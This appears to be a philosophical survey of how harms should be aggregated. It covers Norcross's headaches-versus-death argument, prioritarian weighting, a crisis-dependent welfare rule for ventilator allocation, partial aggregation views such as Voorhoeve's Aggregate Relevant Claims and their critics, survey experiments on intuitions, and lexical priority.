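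The earlier article *Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) draws a more alarming conclusion. If enough headaches are worse than a death, a consequentialist must accept that it is permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent the headaches. Norcross supports the claim that enough headaches are worse partly with a sequence of ever milder injuries, and partly by pointing out that raising a speed limit is sometimes an improvement, even though a few people die and the many who benefit gain only convenience.

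### Explaining the judgements and justifying them

Beckers and colleagues think Norcross's argument combines judgements about two different risks. He supports the first with a story about poisonous gas in a city, and the second with the drive for tablets. People drive every day without being killed, so they treat the risk of driving as practically zero. The gas is unfamiliar and frightening, so they treat its risk as larger than it is. If we multiply each harm by its perceived probability, the gas comes out worse than one death and the drive comes out better than the headaches. The two judgements are then about different amounts of perceived harm, so someone can accept both and still believe, without contradiction, that a death is worse than any number of headaches.

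This may explain what people think, but it does not show that they are right. Beckers and colleagues mention that after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, presumably because they overestimated the risk of another attack, and that deaths rose significantly as a result. An official who adopted the public's perceptions would make the same mistake. If five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, about five will die, whether the cause is gas or traffic.

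We can also restate the argument using only one risk. If five million people drive to the pharmacy, about five of them will die, which is worse than one death. Someone who wants to avoid Norcross's conclusion must say that the drivers should put up with their headaches. Perhaps they should if they are ignoring the danger, but a driver might know the risk exactly and think it worth taking.

Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar preference: most people would rather drive at the speed limit than at 80% of it, even after learning that the slower speed cuts the risk of a fatal accident from one in a million to one in two million. Beckers and colleagues give a fast trip a utility of 1, a slower one 0.9 and a fatal crash −1,000,000. With those numbers, the preference for speed looks like a failure to take the risk seriously. But if a crash counted as anything milder than about −200,000, the time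 saved would be worth the extra risk, and people could prefer the faster trip without misjudging the probability. So the example does not show that informed drivers are making a mistake.

Beckers and colleagues also suggest that a single death seems worse than any number of headaches because all the harm falls on one person. Their formula adds up everyone's harm, then adds a fixed penalty if the average harm to some protected group, which may be a single person, exceeds the average for the whole population by more than a set amount. Such a penalty only raises the number of headaches needed to outweigh the death. If the penalty is 10,000, the death counts as 100 and each headache counts as 0.001, then more than 10.1 million headaches still outweigh the death. Protecting the individual against any number of headaches would require an infinite penalty or a rule that does not add harms together.

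### Whose loss, and whose gain?

A better reason to resist Norcross's conclusion is that each driver runs a risk to cure her own headache, whereas a person who dies to prevent other people's headaches gets nothing in return. John Rawls made a similar objection to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Someone can sensibly accept pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because she gets the benefit herself. Rawls thought utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons by extending this reasoning to a whole society, where one person's gain does not make up for another's loss.

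Harsanyi's argument does not obviously make this mistake, because in the proof we asked separately what was good for Maya and what was good for Tom. A utilitarian can also admit that the person who dies receives no compensation and still think the death is the lesser evil. The objection is strongest as a point about justification, in Scanlon's sense, because none of the people spared could cite anything worse than a headache. Someone who finds that decisive has to reject ex ante Pareto, at least when a policy that offers everyone good prospects is sure to kill somebody.

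The separateness of persons may not explain why people dislike adding harms, because many of them also dislike it within a single life. Larry Temkin holds that mild discomfort throughout a life, however long, would be preferable to two years of excruciating torture. The same person would bear either harm, so nobody suffers for someone else's benefit. If Temkin is right, something about the difference between mild and terrible pain limits adding even when only one person is involved.

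Defenders of adding up harms often reply that our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. Nobody can picture five million headaches, and we probably picture a billion no differently from a million. Norcross raises the same problem about Temkin's case, where the discomfort might have to last for millions of years before it was worse than the torture. This is a good reason to distrust both a confident feeling that headaches could never add up to a death and the feeling that they could, so we still have to weigh the arguments on each side. The reply also has little force against Scanlon, whose argument does not depend on imagining the crowd.

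Norcross also tries to test the intuition without huge numbers. He describes a life of about fifty years with tasteless food, unfulfilling relationships, a tedious job, a dirty one-room apartment and a constantly sore hangnail. Many people would think this life not worth living. If they are right, it is worse than a very long life that includes two years of torture but is otherwise happy enough to be worth living. No moment of the dreary life is anything like torture, so enough minor misery can apparently outweigh torture. Norcross accepts that this does not prove that hangnail pain alone could ever outweigh it. One could also say that the dreary life is bad because it lacks love and purpose, which are major losses rather than minor miseries.

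### Extra weight for the worse off

Another common complaint about adding is that it ignores how well off people are to begin with. Prioritarians respond by adding up a function of people's well-being instead of well-being itself:

V = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

Here w₁ is the first person's well-being, and g rises more and more slowly as well-being increases. The best option is the one with the highest V. If g is the square root, a fall in well-being from 25 to 16 lowers V by 1, because √25 is 5 and √16 is 4. A fall from 100 to 81 also lowers V by 1, because √100 is 10 and √81 is 9. A loss of 9 to the worse-off person therefore counts the same as a loss of 19 to the better-off one.

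Suppose Nina is at 25 and Omar is at 100, and one of them must bear the loss.

| Rule | Nina falls from 25 to 16 | Omar falls from 100 to 81 | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding losses | Total loss 9 | Total loss 19 | Nina |
| Minimax | Greatest loss 9 | Greatest loss 19 | Nina |
| Adding square roots | V falls by 1 | V falls by 1 | Either |
| Maximin | Lowest level 16 | Lowest level 25 | Omar |

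In this case minimax does no more for the worse off than plain adding. A function that gave more priority to the worse off than the square root does would favour Nina. Negative numbers also have no real square roots, so the square root function can't represent lives that are worse than no life at all. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention a function that can, 1 − e^(−w), where w is well-being.

Even with priority for the worse off, many small losses can outweigh a great one. If one person falls from 100 to 0, V drops by 10. If someone else falls from 100 to 99, V drops by about 0.0501. So if 200 people lose one unit each, V drops by slightly more than 10, and this view favors letting one person lose everything instead. Under plain adding, 101 people would be enough, so the priority roughly doubles the number required, whereas minimax spares the one person however many others would lose a unit.

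Giving priority to the worse off can also work against the person with the most to lose. If the others start at 25 and fall to 24, each loss lowers V by about 0.101, so 99 of them outweigh the fall from 100 to 0, fewer than plain adding would require. Under any function that gives each small loss a fixed value above zero and the great loss a finite value, enough small losses will outweigh the great one. Prioritarianism is therefore a form of full aggregation, and someone who objects to sacrificing a life to prevent headaches has the same objection to it.

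Prioritarians also face a choice about risk. Suppose Maya, the only person affected, can have either a certain well-being of 40 or an even chance of 100 or 0. The gamble gives her a higher expected well-being, 50, but a lower average square root of well-being, 5 rather than about 6.3. If higher expected well-being is better for Maya, a prioritarian who ranks options by the average square root recommends the option that is worse for her. That prioritarian must either reject ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone affected better prospects, or deny that the gamble is better for Maya.

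### Changing the rule in a crisis

Adding up the square roots of people's well-being gives the same ranking of outcomes if we double or halve everyone's well-being. Some hospitals seem to reason differently. In normal times they often treat the sickest patients first, but in an emergency they may switch to those most likely to survive. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) cites New York State's 2015 guidelines, which aimed to save the most lives if a flu pandemic left too few ventilators. It also describes a New Orleans hospital cut off by Hurricane Katrina in 2005, where staff first evacuated the patients who could walk and left the critically ill until last.

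Echenique and colleagues try to capture this change in a single rule. A natural approach is to use the utilitarian rule when overall welfare is below a threshold, and the Rawlsian rule (another name for maximin) when welfare is at or above that threshold. But overall welfare depends partly on which rule we use to measure it. Suppose there is one ventilator, which would raise a frail patient's chance of survival from 10% to 20% or a stronger patient's from 50% to 100%. A utilitarian planner gives it to the stronger patient, for an average chance of 55%. A Rawlsian planner gives it to the frail patient, which makes the lowest chance 20%.

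If the threshold is 0.4, neither decision is consistent. If the planner believes there is a crisis, she uses the utilitarian rule, and the resulting 0.55 implies that there is no crisis. If she believes times are normal, she uses the Rawlsian rule, and the resulting 0.2 implies that there is a crisis.

To avoid this, Echenique and colleagues require the welfare level that determines the rule to equal the welfare level the rule produces. In their ventilator model, welfare v satisfies:

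v = (1 − ρ(v)) × mean + ρ(v) × minimum

The mean is the average chance of survival, the minimum is the worst-off patient's chance, and ρ(v) is the weight on the worst-off patient. This weight rises from 0 to 1 as v does, so the rule is close to utilitarian when welfare is low and close to Rawlsian when it is high. In the simplest version ρ(v) equals v, and solving the equation gives:

v = mean / (1 + mean − minimum)

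To see the rule change, imagine 100 patients, 20 of them frail, with the same chances of survival as the two patients above.

| Ventilators | Who gets them first | Expected survivors | Lowest chance of survival | Welfare v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Stronger patients | 79.5 | 10% | 0.469 |
| 75 | Frail patients | 71.5 | 20% | 0.472 |
| 30 | Stronger patients | 57 | 10% | 0.388 |
| 30 | Frail patients | 49 | 20% | 0.380 |

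The planner treats the frail patients first when she has 75 ventilators, but the stronger ones first when she has 30. Echenique and colleagues prove that such a tipping point always exists. As ventilators become scarcer, a smaller share of frail patients is enough to make the planner favour the stronger ones.

Putting the frail patients first reduces the expected number of survivors by eight at either level of supply. The increase in the lowest chance of survival is also the same at both levels. The planner accepts the loss of eight lives when the hospital is better equipped but not when it is worse equipped, only because overall welfare is lower in the second case. The families of the eight might reasonably ask why their relatives' lives mattered less when the hospital was better equipped.

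The rule also departs from full aggregation, because it averages over everyone but gives the worst-off patient a separate weight. Suppose a very large population has a mean chance of 0.7 and a minimum of 0.2, and the planner must either lower the worst-off patient's chance to 0.1 or lower everyone else's by 0.01. The first option reduces v to about 0.44 and the second to about 0.46, so the planner chooses the second and protects the worst-off patient, however many others there are.

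Hospital practice is only limited evidence for the model. When there is enough equipment for everyone, treating the sickest first may cause no extra deaths, because the others can safely wait. A doctor who always tried to save the most lives could then follow both policies without changing her values. To find out whether people care more about the worst off in good times, we would need cases from those times in which helping the worst off means saving fewer lives.

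Echenique and colleagues also work out the opposite rule, which moves towards maximin as welfare falls, and they do not claim that concern for the worst off should always fall in a crisis. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, for example, Indonesia directed scholarships to its poorest students to keep them in school. Similarly, we might prefer two people earning $50,000 each to one earning $95,000 and the other $25,000. If all these incomes were doubled, we might instead prefer $190,000 and $50,000 to $100,000 each, because nobody would be close to poverty. The inequality is proportionally the same in both cases, but the poorer person is worse off in the first, which suggests that a minimum standard of living may matter more here than the overall level of welfare.

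## Can many smaller harms outweigh a great one only when they are close in severity?

Utilitarians and prioritarians have to accept that enough headaches outweigh a death. Defenders of partial aggregation want to avoid that result while still letting enough cases of paraplegia outweigh a death.

Adjusting the weights given to harms won't explain how enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death when no number of headaches could. If a death counted as infinitely bad, no number of cases of paraplegia could outweigh it either. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, considers making each further case of a harm add less to the total, so that the total for headaches approaches a limit below the badness of a death. But each further severe disability would also add less, and once the numbers were large enough, one more would add almost nothing. A doctor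 would then have to spare n people a disability and one person a headache rather than spare n + 1 people the disability. Defenders of partial aggregation therefore leave the weights alone and restrict which harms count.

### Voorhoeve's five clauses

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, sets out the version that most of the later debate is about. He calls it Aggregate Relevant Claims, and it has five clauses:

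1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when the decision-maker cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough in comparison with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The decision-maker should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, counting each by its strength.

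We can apply this to the flood if we assume again that opening a gate onto someone is no worse than failing to rescue him. The engineer can spare any two of the three groups but not all three, so their claims compete. The easterner has the strongest claim. A lost leg is relevant to a death, as we assumed earlier, but a headache is not, so the headaches don't count. Opening the south gate satisfies the claims of the northerners and the easterner, for a total of 300 + 100 = 400. Opening the east gate satisfies only the northerners' 300, and leaving the gates closed satisfies only the easterner's 100, so she should open the south gate. If the headaches counted, she should open the east gate, because that would satisfy claims worth 300 + 1,000 = 1,300.

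### What people may keep for themselves

To decide which claims are relevant, Voorhoeve asks what a person may refuse to sacrifice for a stranger. Suppose a stranger will die unless you give up a leg. Many people think you may refuse, even though a life matters more than a leg from an impartial point of view. You could not refuse if you would only suffer a migraine. Voorhoeve extends this reasoning to choices made by a third party, holding that a weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one if the person with the weaker claim would be permitted to put it first. On this test, a lost leg is relevant to a death, as the flood example assumed.

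Steuwer, who borrows the test, explains why the southerners have no complaint. Each of them is entitled to care more about herself than about a stranger, but not to let the easterner die to avoid a headache. She can hardly complain if the engineer, who has no special concern for her, also refuses to let the easterner die to prevent that headache. A northerner still has a claim that the engineer must weigh.

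In later work, Voorhoeve puts the test in terms of sympathy. On this version, we should count a claim if and only if we could sympathise with the claimant's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim.

Kamm and the philosopher Victor Tadros both reject the link between relevance and personal sacrifice. They think that someone may refuse to give up a finger to save a stranger's life, but that we should not save any number of fingers instead of a life. Parfit's reply to Taurek suggests why these judgements differ. A person's permission to favour her own arm doesn't pass to anyone else, so it is unclear why her permission to keep her finger should affect what a neutral rescuer counts. Tadros instead treats relevance as a basic moral fact that nothing else explains. That avoids the counterexample, but people who disagree about whether a particular harm is relevant can then appeal only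 to their intuitions.

### Choices that go round in a circle

Partial aggregation gave the engineer a consistent ranking in the original flood. Suppose instead that opening the south gate would break 1,000 people's ankles, and that a broken ankle counts as 1 and is relevant to a lost leg but not to a death.

| Options available | Reason | What the engineer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed gates or east gate | Lost legs outweigh the death by 300 to 100 | Open the east gate |
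| East gate or south gate | Broken ankles are irrelevant to a death | Open the south gate |
| Closed gates or south gate | Broken ankles outweigh lost legs by 1,000 to 300 | Keep the gates closed |

So she should prefer opening the east gate to keeping the gates closed, opening the south gate to opening the east gate, and keeping the gates closed to opening the south gate. When all three options are available, she should open the south gate, because a life is at stake and that makes the broken ankles irrelevant. But if the east gate then rusts shut, she should keep the gates closed and let thirty people lose their legs, even though she was never going to open the east gate. This violates contraction consistency, the principle that if an option is best in a larger set, it is also best in any smaller set that includes it.

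Voorhoeve and Kamm reply that the third option changes the situation morally. While the east gate works, sparing the ankles means letting the easterner die or letting others lose their legs, and it would be disrespectful to him to count broken ankles against his life. Once the gate rusts shut, he is safe, so counting the ankles no longer disrespects him. Tomlin finds this reply convincing and points out that even utilitarians can face such circles. Suppose they must give a prize to one of three candidates, and giving it to A would please other people most, then B, then C. But C would be so miserable at losing to A in particular that C should win if only those two were competing. Then A should beat B, B should beat C, and C should beat A.

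Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve does not solve the problems that come from choosing in a circle. She traces one traditional worry to Frank Ramsey: someone with circular preferences would pay a little for each exchange and end up with what they had at the start, but less money. The reply about respect also looks weaker from the northerners' side than from the easterner's, because whether the northerners keep their legs depends on whether a gate that nobody intends to open works.

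### A billion mild impairments

Within each group in the flood, everyone faces the same harm. Tomlin argues that partial aggregation faces worse problems when people in the same group face different harms. In his cases, a severe impairment is relevant to a death, and a mild impairment is relevant to a severe one but not to a death. For illustration, a death counts as 99, a severe impairment as 10 and a mild one as 1.1.

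The fourth clause compares each claim with the strongest one competing with it. That could mean the strongest claim anywhere in the choice or the strongest claim on the other side. Suppose it means the latter. A rescuer can save either Group A, one dying person, or Group B, ten people facing severe impairment. Group B's claims total 100 and Group A's total 99, so she should save Group B. Then one person facing mild impairment joins Group A, and a billion join Group B. The newcomer in Group A competes with people facing severe impairment, so his claim counts and raises his group's total to 100.1. The billion compete with a dying person, so their claims do not count and their group's total stays at 100. The rescuer should therefore switch to Group A, even though Group B gained a billion claims and Group A gained one.

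Tomlin thinks this breaks a principle that defenders of partial aggregation should accept, which is that equally strong claims deserve equal weight in deciding whom to save. Respect for the dying person cannot explain the switch, because the rescuer was already prepared to let her die for the sake of the ten.

The other reading also has a problem, because adding a claim to a group can make the group less worth saving. Tomlin thinks this should never happen. Suppose a lifeboat crew can save either 100 people from mild impairment or ten from severe impairment. They set off towards the 100, whose claims total 110 against 100 for the ten. On the way, they learn that the 100 have with them another person, who will die unless rescued. Death is now the strongest claim in the choice, so the mild impairments no longer count, and the ten outweigh the dying person by 100 to 99. On this reading, the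 crew should now turn round and save the ten.

Tomlin then tries a compromise: a claim counts if it passes the first test or is at least as strong as another claim that does. Suppose the rescuer must choose between saving one dying person and sparing a huge crowd a mild impairment. Under this rule, she should save the dying person. But if somebody facing a mild impairment joins the dying person, his claim counts because it competes with equal claims in the crowd. The crowd's claims are as strong as his, so they count too. A large enough crowd now wins, even though the only change was an extra claim on the dying person's side. Tomlin fears that no rule of this kind can satisfy both principles. If it uses one standard of relevance for the whole choice, an extra claim can count against the group it joins, and if it uses several, equal claims can receive unequal weight.

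### Matching claims in turn

Tadros gives up the assumption that a claim counts either in the whole choice or not at all. On his view, relevance is local. A mild impairment cannot count against a death, but it can still count against a severe impairment in the same choice. Van Gils develops a version of this called sequential claims-matching. The rescuer first matches the strongest claims against opposing claims that are relevant to them. She then repeats this with the strongest remaining claims until only one side has any left.

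This procedure deals with both of Tomlin's main cases. The ten severe impairments outweigh the death by 1. The mild impairment in Group A narrowly outweighs that remainder, but the billion in Group B then easily outweigh what is left, so the rescuer stays with Group B. In the lifeboat case, the death offsets nearly all the claims of the ten, and the 100 mild impairments outweigh the rest, so the crew keep going.

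In a case of Kamm's, a doctor has enough medicine to save either Albert or Betty, who are both dying. If she saves Betty, she will have just enough left to cure Collin's sore throat. On a local view, the two deaths balance and only the sore throat remains, so the doctor must save Betty. On a global view, a sore throat is irrelevant when lives are at stake, so the doctor may toss a coin. Kamm thinks it would be unfair and disrespectful to Albert to deny him any chance of survival because of Collin's sore throat.

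Kamm thinks a further life should break a tie, as when Alex's claim is added to Aaron's, so she objects only to tie-breakers that are trivial beside a life. A coin toss gives Albert an even chance of living, and Collin an even chance of keeping his sore throat for a week. Collin's risk seems worth accepting, provided that the chance itself is worth something to Albert. Steuwer notes that some philosophers doubt Kamm's verdict and would let trivial harms break ties.

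### Horton's two wards

Because the local view matches claims in turn, it also faces an objection from the philosopher Joe Horton, who argues that every form of partial aggregation fails in one of two ways. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, illustrates both with hospital wards. In the example, a death counts as 8, paraplegia as 4, a lost limb as 2 and a lost finger as 1. Paraplegia and a lost limb are relevant to a death, but a lost finger is relevant only to paraplegia and a lost limb.

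The hospital's director can treat Ward A, where one patient is dying, or Ward B, where 1,000 patients will each lose a finger. She chooses Ward A. Then 100 patients facing paraplegia join Ward A, and five facing the loss of a limb join Ward B. If she matches the strongest claims first, the five lost limbs outweigh the death by 10 to 8. The lost fingers can now count against the paraplegia, which they outweigh by 1,000 to 400, so by this method she should switch to Ward B. Yet Ward A gained more patients than Ward B, and their conditions were worse. Steuwer discusses a related example of Horton's in which adding the same claims to both sides reverses the choice.

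Horton's other objection concerns combining groups. With the same weights, partial aggregation gives these verdicts:

| Choice | Whom to treat |
|---|---|
| 1 dying patient or 5 patients losing a limb | The 5 losing a limb |
| 100 facing paraplegia or 1,000 losing a finger | The 1,000 losing a finger |
| 1 dying patient or 1,000 losing a finger | The dying patient |
| 100 facing paraplegia or 5 losing a limb | The 100 facing paraplegia |

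Suppose administrators put the dying patient and the paraplegia patients in one ward, and everyone losing a limb or finger in another. If combining two winning groups always produces a winning group, the first two rows imply that the director should treat the limb and finger patients, while the last two imply that she should treat the dying patient and the paraplegia patients. She cannot do both, so anyone who accepts all four verdicts has to reject that assumption about combining groups.

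Hart concludes that Horton has not found a dilemma, because partial aggregationists must accept only the second result and can avoid the first, which Hart considers devastating. To avoid it, he proposes matching claims with the relevant opposing claims closest to them in strength. The director then weighs the five lost limbs against the paraplegia rather than the death. The paraplegia outweighs them, and no relevant claim remains to oppose the dying patient's, so she treats the first ward.

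He defends the second result by noting that combining things often changes their value. One bookend is of little use without the other, and a football team can lose even though each of its players is better than the opponent in the same position. In the hospital, the merger puts the lost fingers in competition with a death, and it also lets the director compare lost limbs with paraplegia, which is closer to them in severity than death is. Hart thinks patients can more easily accept losing to people with conditions like their own.

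Horton tries to make the second result look absurd by imagining a rescuer with two pairs of buttons, who can press one button in each pair. The first pair lets her save either the dying patient or the limbs, and the second lets her save either the paraplegia patients or the fingers. If her arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, she seems to face two separate choices and should save the limbs and then the fingers. If her arms are slightly longer, so that she can reach both pairs at once, she seems to face a single choice and may save the dying patient and the paraplegia patients instead.

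Hart answers that arm length is irrelevant. The choices are separate if she can combine the buttons freely. They are a single choice if the buttons are wired so that saving the limbs rules out saving the paraplegia patients, and saving the fingers rules out saving the dying patient.

Hart's reply leads to another failure of contraction consistency. When the buttons are independent, the rescuer has four possible combinations and should save the limbs and the fingers. If a wiring fault removes the two mixed combinations, neither of which she would have chosen, she should instead save the dying patient and the paraplegia patients. Someone who already accepts what happens when the east gate rusts shut may not mind, but the reply won't persuade anyone who found that case troubling.

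### Giving the dying a veto

Steuwer tries to keep Kamm's verdict about the sore throat without bringing back Tomlin's problems. On his hybrid view, the rescuer balances claims in turn, starting with the strongest, and may balance one claim against another only if the two are relevant to each other. Anyone with a strong claim can also veto counting claims that are irrelevant to hers, if counting them would mean she is not saved.

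Both rules rest on the idea that we owe a respectful justification to each person we fail to save. We can respectfully tell a dying man that we prevented many cases of paraplegia instead of saving him, but not that we prevented headaches instead.

Albert can therefore veto Collin's sore throat, which leaves the doctor with a tie. The dying patient in Ward A can veto the lost fingers, so the director does not switch wards. In the lifeboat case, counting the mild impairments helps the dying person, so she has no reason to veto them. When a billion people with mild impairments join Group B, a veto would not help the dying person in Group A, because the ten severe impairments outweigh her claim anyway. The rescuer therefore counts the billion and stays with Group B.

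Steuwer gives up symmetry by counting weak claims when they support the person with the strongest claim, but not when they would prevent her rescue. Suppose Group A contains one dying person and one facing mild impairment, and Group B contains ten people facing severe impairment. With the weights used for Tomlin's cases, Group A wins by 100.1 to 100. If one more dying person joins each group, the one in Group B can veto the mild impairment, and Group B wins by 199 to 198. Steuwer accepts that adding equal claims to both sides can reverse the choice, because the rescuer would then have to justify saving Group A to a dying person in Group B, and could not do so by citing a mild impairment.

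Hart objects that Steuwer still faces a version of Horton's first problem. For example, if a second person with a mild impairment joins Group A at the same time, Group A gains more than Group B does, but the rescuer still switches from Group A to Group B.

### One line for every choice

Defenders of partial aggregation rarely say exactly which harms are relevant to which, or how many lesser harms outweigh a greater one. Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, report the complaint that this leaves policymakers with no definite rule, whereas health services that add up years of healthy life have an established method. Critics also ask how to decide whether a harm is relevant when it is only probable.

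Liao and Lim (2024) propose a fixed threshold in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*. Harms above it count against one another in any combination, while harms below it never count against those above. They suggest basing the threshold on what human beings need to pursue the basic activities of a good life, such as deep relationships, knowledge and pleasure. Death, paralysis and the loss of a limb or even a finger fall above it, while liver spots, grazes and hangovers fall below. A mild headache caused by a brain tumour falls above the threshold, but one caused by eating ice cream too quickly falls below it.

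The circles disappear because a harm's relevance no longer depends on what else is at stake. In the flood with broken ankles, the ankles presumably fall above the line, since Liao and Lim treat a broken bone as a matter of basic health. All three groups then count in every comparison, and the engineer opens the east gate, which does the least total harm. But she would also open the east gate if the only alternative were the south gate, and so kill one person to spare a thousand people broken ankles. Many people want partial aggregation in order to avoid results like this.

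A fixed line also separates harms that are almost the same. If a one-inch cut falls just above the line and a 0.9-inch cut just below it, we should prevent one longer cut rather than any number of shorter ones, and enough of the longer cuts would outweigh a death. Liao and Lim reply that the two cuts would then differ in kind, because only the longer one would affect the body's basic functions. They also allow that the line may be fuzzy, with an indeterminate zone between, say, half an inch and an inch and a half.

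Every view that restricts aggregation is vague about when a smaller harm is relevant to a greater one. A ten-second headache is presumably irrelevant to a lifelong one, and nobody can say how many seconds would make it relevant. This vagueness is less of a problem if relevance depends on how close the two harms are in severity. Two nearly equal harms are then relevant to each other wherever the boundary lies, so a comparative view never favors preventing one slightly longer cut over preventing a million slightly shorter ones.

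Liao and Lim's view has a different drawback for harms below the line. If we can prevent liver spots in either five people or ten, they think we may help either group and have no duty to help anyone. They reject a duty to help the ten because of what would follow if we could also save one life on each side. If we still had to help the ten, we would be choosing whose life to save on the basis of liver spots, much as with Collin's sore throat. If we didn't, adding one life to each side would have changed the verdict. Their position is consistent, but it is hard to believe that someone who could remove a stranger's liver spots by waving a wand would have no duty to do so.

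### What people say when asked

Philosophers on all sides of this debate appeal to what most people would think. Kneer and Viehoff recruited 383 Americans online for three experiments to find out. They analysed the answers of 324, excluding people who failed attention or comprehension checks or answered too quickly.

In the first experiment, 77 participants advised a hospital manager who could afford one new operating room. Each quarter, the room could treat either ten patients with one condition or a larger number with a milder one. Participants either named the number at which the manager should choose the milder condition or said that no number would be enough. The conditions were appendicitis, which kills if untreated; a non-cancerous growth in the lining of the brain that causes constant headaches; knee damage that aches for an hour a day; and a cyst on the hand that causes mild pain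 about once a month.

| Ten patients with | Growth causing headaches | Knee damage | Cyst on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 68% | 82% | 94% |
| Growth causing headaches | | 56% | 82% |
| Knee damage | | | 86% |

The figures show how many participants said that no number of patients with the condition at the top could outweigh ten patients with the condition at the side. 58% said this for some pairs but not others, which Kneer and Viehoff count as partial aggregation. Another 39% said it for every pair, and 3% never said it. Women and older people were somewhat more likely to reject such trade-offs, but Kneer and Viehoff found no link with education, philosophical expertise, styles of thinking or broader moral outlook.

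These answers are strong evidence against the idea that full aggregation is common sense, but weaker evidence for the other half of partial aggregation, that enough harms of similar severity can outweigh a greater one. In each of the six pairs, a majority refused to trade at any number, although the 56% for headaches and knee damage could easily have been chance. The conditions did not include paraplegia, the philosophers' usual example. Anyone who gave mixed answers counted as a partial aggregator, even if she refused to trade when the harms were close in severity and agreed when they were far apart.

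The second experiment, with 109 participants, was based on Kamm's sore-throat case. Sally has one dose of antidote and can save either of two women bitten by a cobra. In one version, one woman's husband has a headache that will pass in half an hour, and Sally has an aspirin she could give him. Here, 55.2% said she should toss a coin. In the other version, a mosquito has infected the husband with a disease that will give him a mild headache about once a week unless Sally treats it. In this case, 21.6% favoured a coin toss, and 66.7% said she should save the woman whose husband she could also help.

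Kneer and Viehoff conclude that defenders of local relevance have to reject a widespread intuition, since they would let even the half-hour headache determine the choice. But the second version is a problem for the global view. Few partial aggregationists would say that a mild weekly headache is relevant to a death, yet two-thirds of participants let it determine which woman lived. Perhaps people ignore small benefits only when they are very small.

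The third experiment tested whether people's views about relevance match their views about personal sacrifice, as Voorhoeve's justification suggests they should. Its 138 participants first considered a hospital near a sawmill that could either save one patient every three months from a fatal head injury or save many severed fingers. Most participants (65.9%) said it should save the life however many fingers were at stake. This judgment conflicts with Liao and Lim's view, which places the loss of a finger above their threshold and so implies that enough lost fingers can outweigh a death.

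Participants then chose the greatest harm they would be morally required to suffer to rescue someone from a burning building. Voorhoeve's test implies that if a finger is irrelevant to a life, they should say they must give up a finger to save one. But about 41% of those who had refused to trade a life for fingers said they were required to suffer only a harm less serious than losing a finger. Another 24% of that group said they must accept anything short of death.

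About 60% of the people who had been willing to trade set the limit below a finger. The gap between 41% and 60% was statistically significant and in the direction Voorhoeve would predict. However, when Kneer and Viehoff used the full scale of sacrifices, the correlation was very small (0.16) and just missed significance. The two sets of judgements are at most loosely connected.

Kneer and Viehoff do not claim to have refuted Voorhoeve. Voorhoeve is explaining how correct views about sacrifice support correct views about relevance, and ordinary people could be wrong about either. The samples were small and entirely American, the first experiment excluded 50 of its 127 recruits, and all three experiments used only a few invented cases. Such surveys can test a philosopher's claim that an intuition is widely shared, which matters when the intuition is the main argument for a theory.

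The answers also matter for policy, because Kneer and Viehoff think the legitimacy of a health service's rules depends partly on whether the public can accept them. A service that simply added up benefits would turn away ten people with appendicitis if it could treat enough people with cysts instead, and 94% of the first group of participants rejected that choice.

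## Is some suffering so severe that no amount of lesser harm outweighs it?

Someone who thinks a hospital should save ten people from appendicitis, however many others have painful cysts, could have either of two reasons. She might think the hospital would wrong the ten by letting them die to prevent something so minor. Or she might think no number of cysts is as bad as ten deaths, in which case she gives death lexical priority over cysts. The term comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letters only when the first letters are the same.

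Voorhoeve's partial aggregation is about what the hospital ought to do, whereas lexical priority in this sense is about how bad outcomes are. Smith notes in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that these judgments can differ, since a person could believe that enough headaches would be worse in total than a death and still think we must choose the headaches. Under partial aggregation, whether a broken ankle counts also depends on what else is at stake, while a lexical ranking stays the same whatever the options are. If deaths and lost legs both have lexical priority over headaches, opening the south gate in the flood has the best outcome, opening the east gate the next best, and leaving both closed the worst. That order doesn't change if one of the gates can't be opened.

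### Mild suffering and happiness

People who give extreme suffering priority may mean that it is worse than any amount of mild suffering, or that no amount of happiness can make up for it. Only the first claim matters in a choice among harms, so the engineer can decide which gate to open without knowing whether happiness could make up for a drowning. A government does need to know this if its policies affect how many people will be born, because a larger population will probably include both more happy lives and more terrible ones.

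Someone can believe that no amount of happiness makes up for some suffering without believing that no amount of lesser suffering adds up to it. Knutsson (2016) imagines that the total value of happiness can never exceed a million units, while some suffering is as bad as two million. No amount of happiness could make up for that suffering, but enough headaches might still add up to it. Conversely, someone could think that bliss can make up for torture but that no number of headaches is as bad as torture.

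The views are connected, though, if enough happiness can make up for any number of headaches. If a billion headaches were as bad as a day of torture, any happiness that made up for the headaches would also make up for the torture. So anyone who thinks that no happiness could make up for the torture must also think that no number of headaches is as bad.

### The sequence argument

The main argument against lexical priority moves from extreme to mild suffering in small steps. Suppose there are 100 levels of pain, from a faint ache at level 1 to agony at level 100, and each feels only slightly different from the next. One person spends an hour at level 100. It would plausibly be worse if ten people each spent an hour at level 99 instead, worse again if 100 people each spent an hour at level 98, and so on. After 99 steps, 10^99 people each have a faint ache for an hour. If each outcome is worse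 than the one before, all those aches together are worse than one person's agony.

The argument has three premises:

- Small Steps: a series of barely different levels connects extreme suffering with mild suffering.
- Trade-Offs: at every level, enough people suffering at the next level down would be worse. The number need not be ten.
- Transitivity: if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

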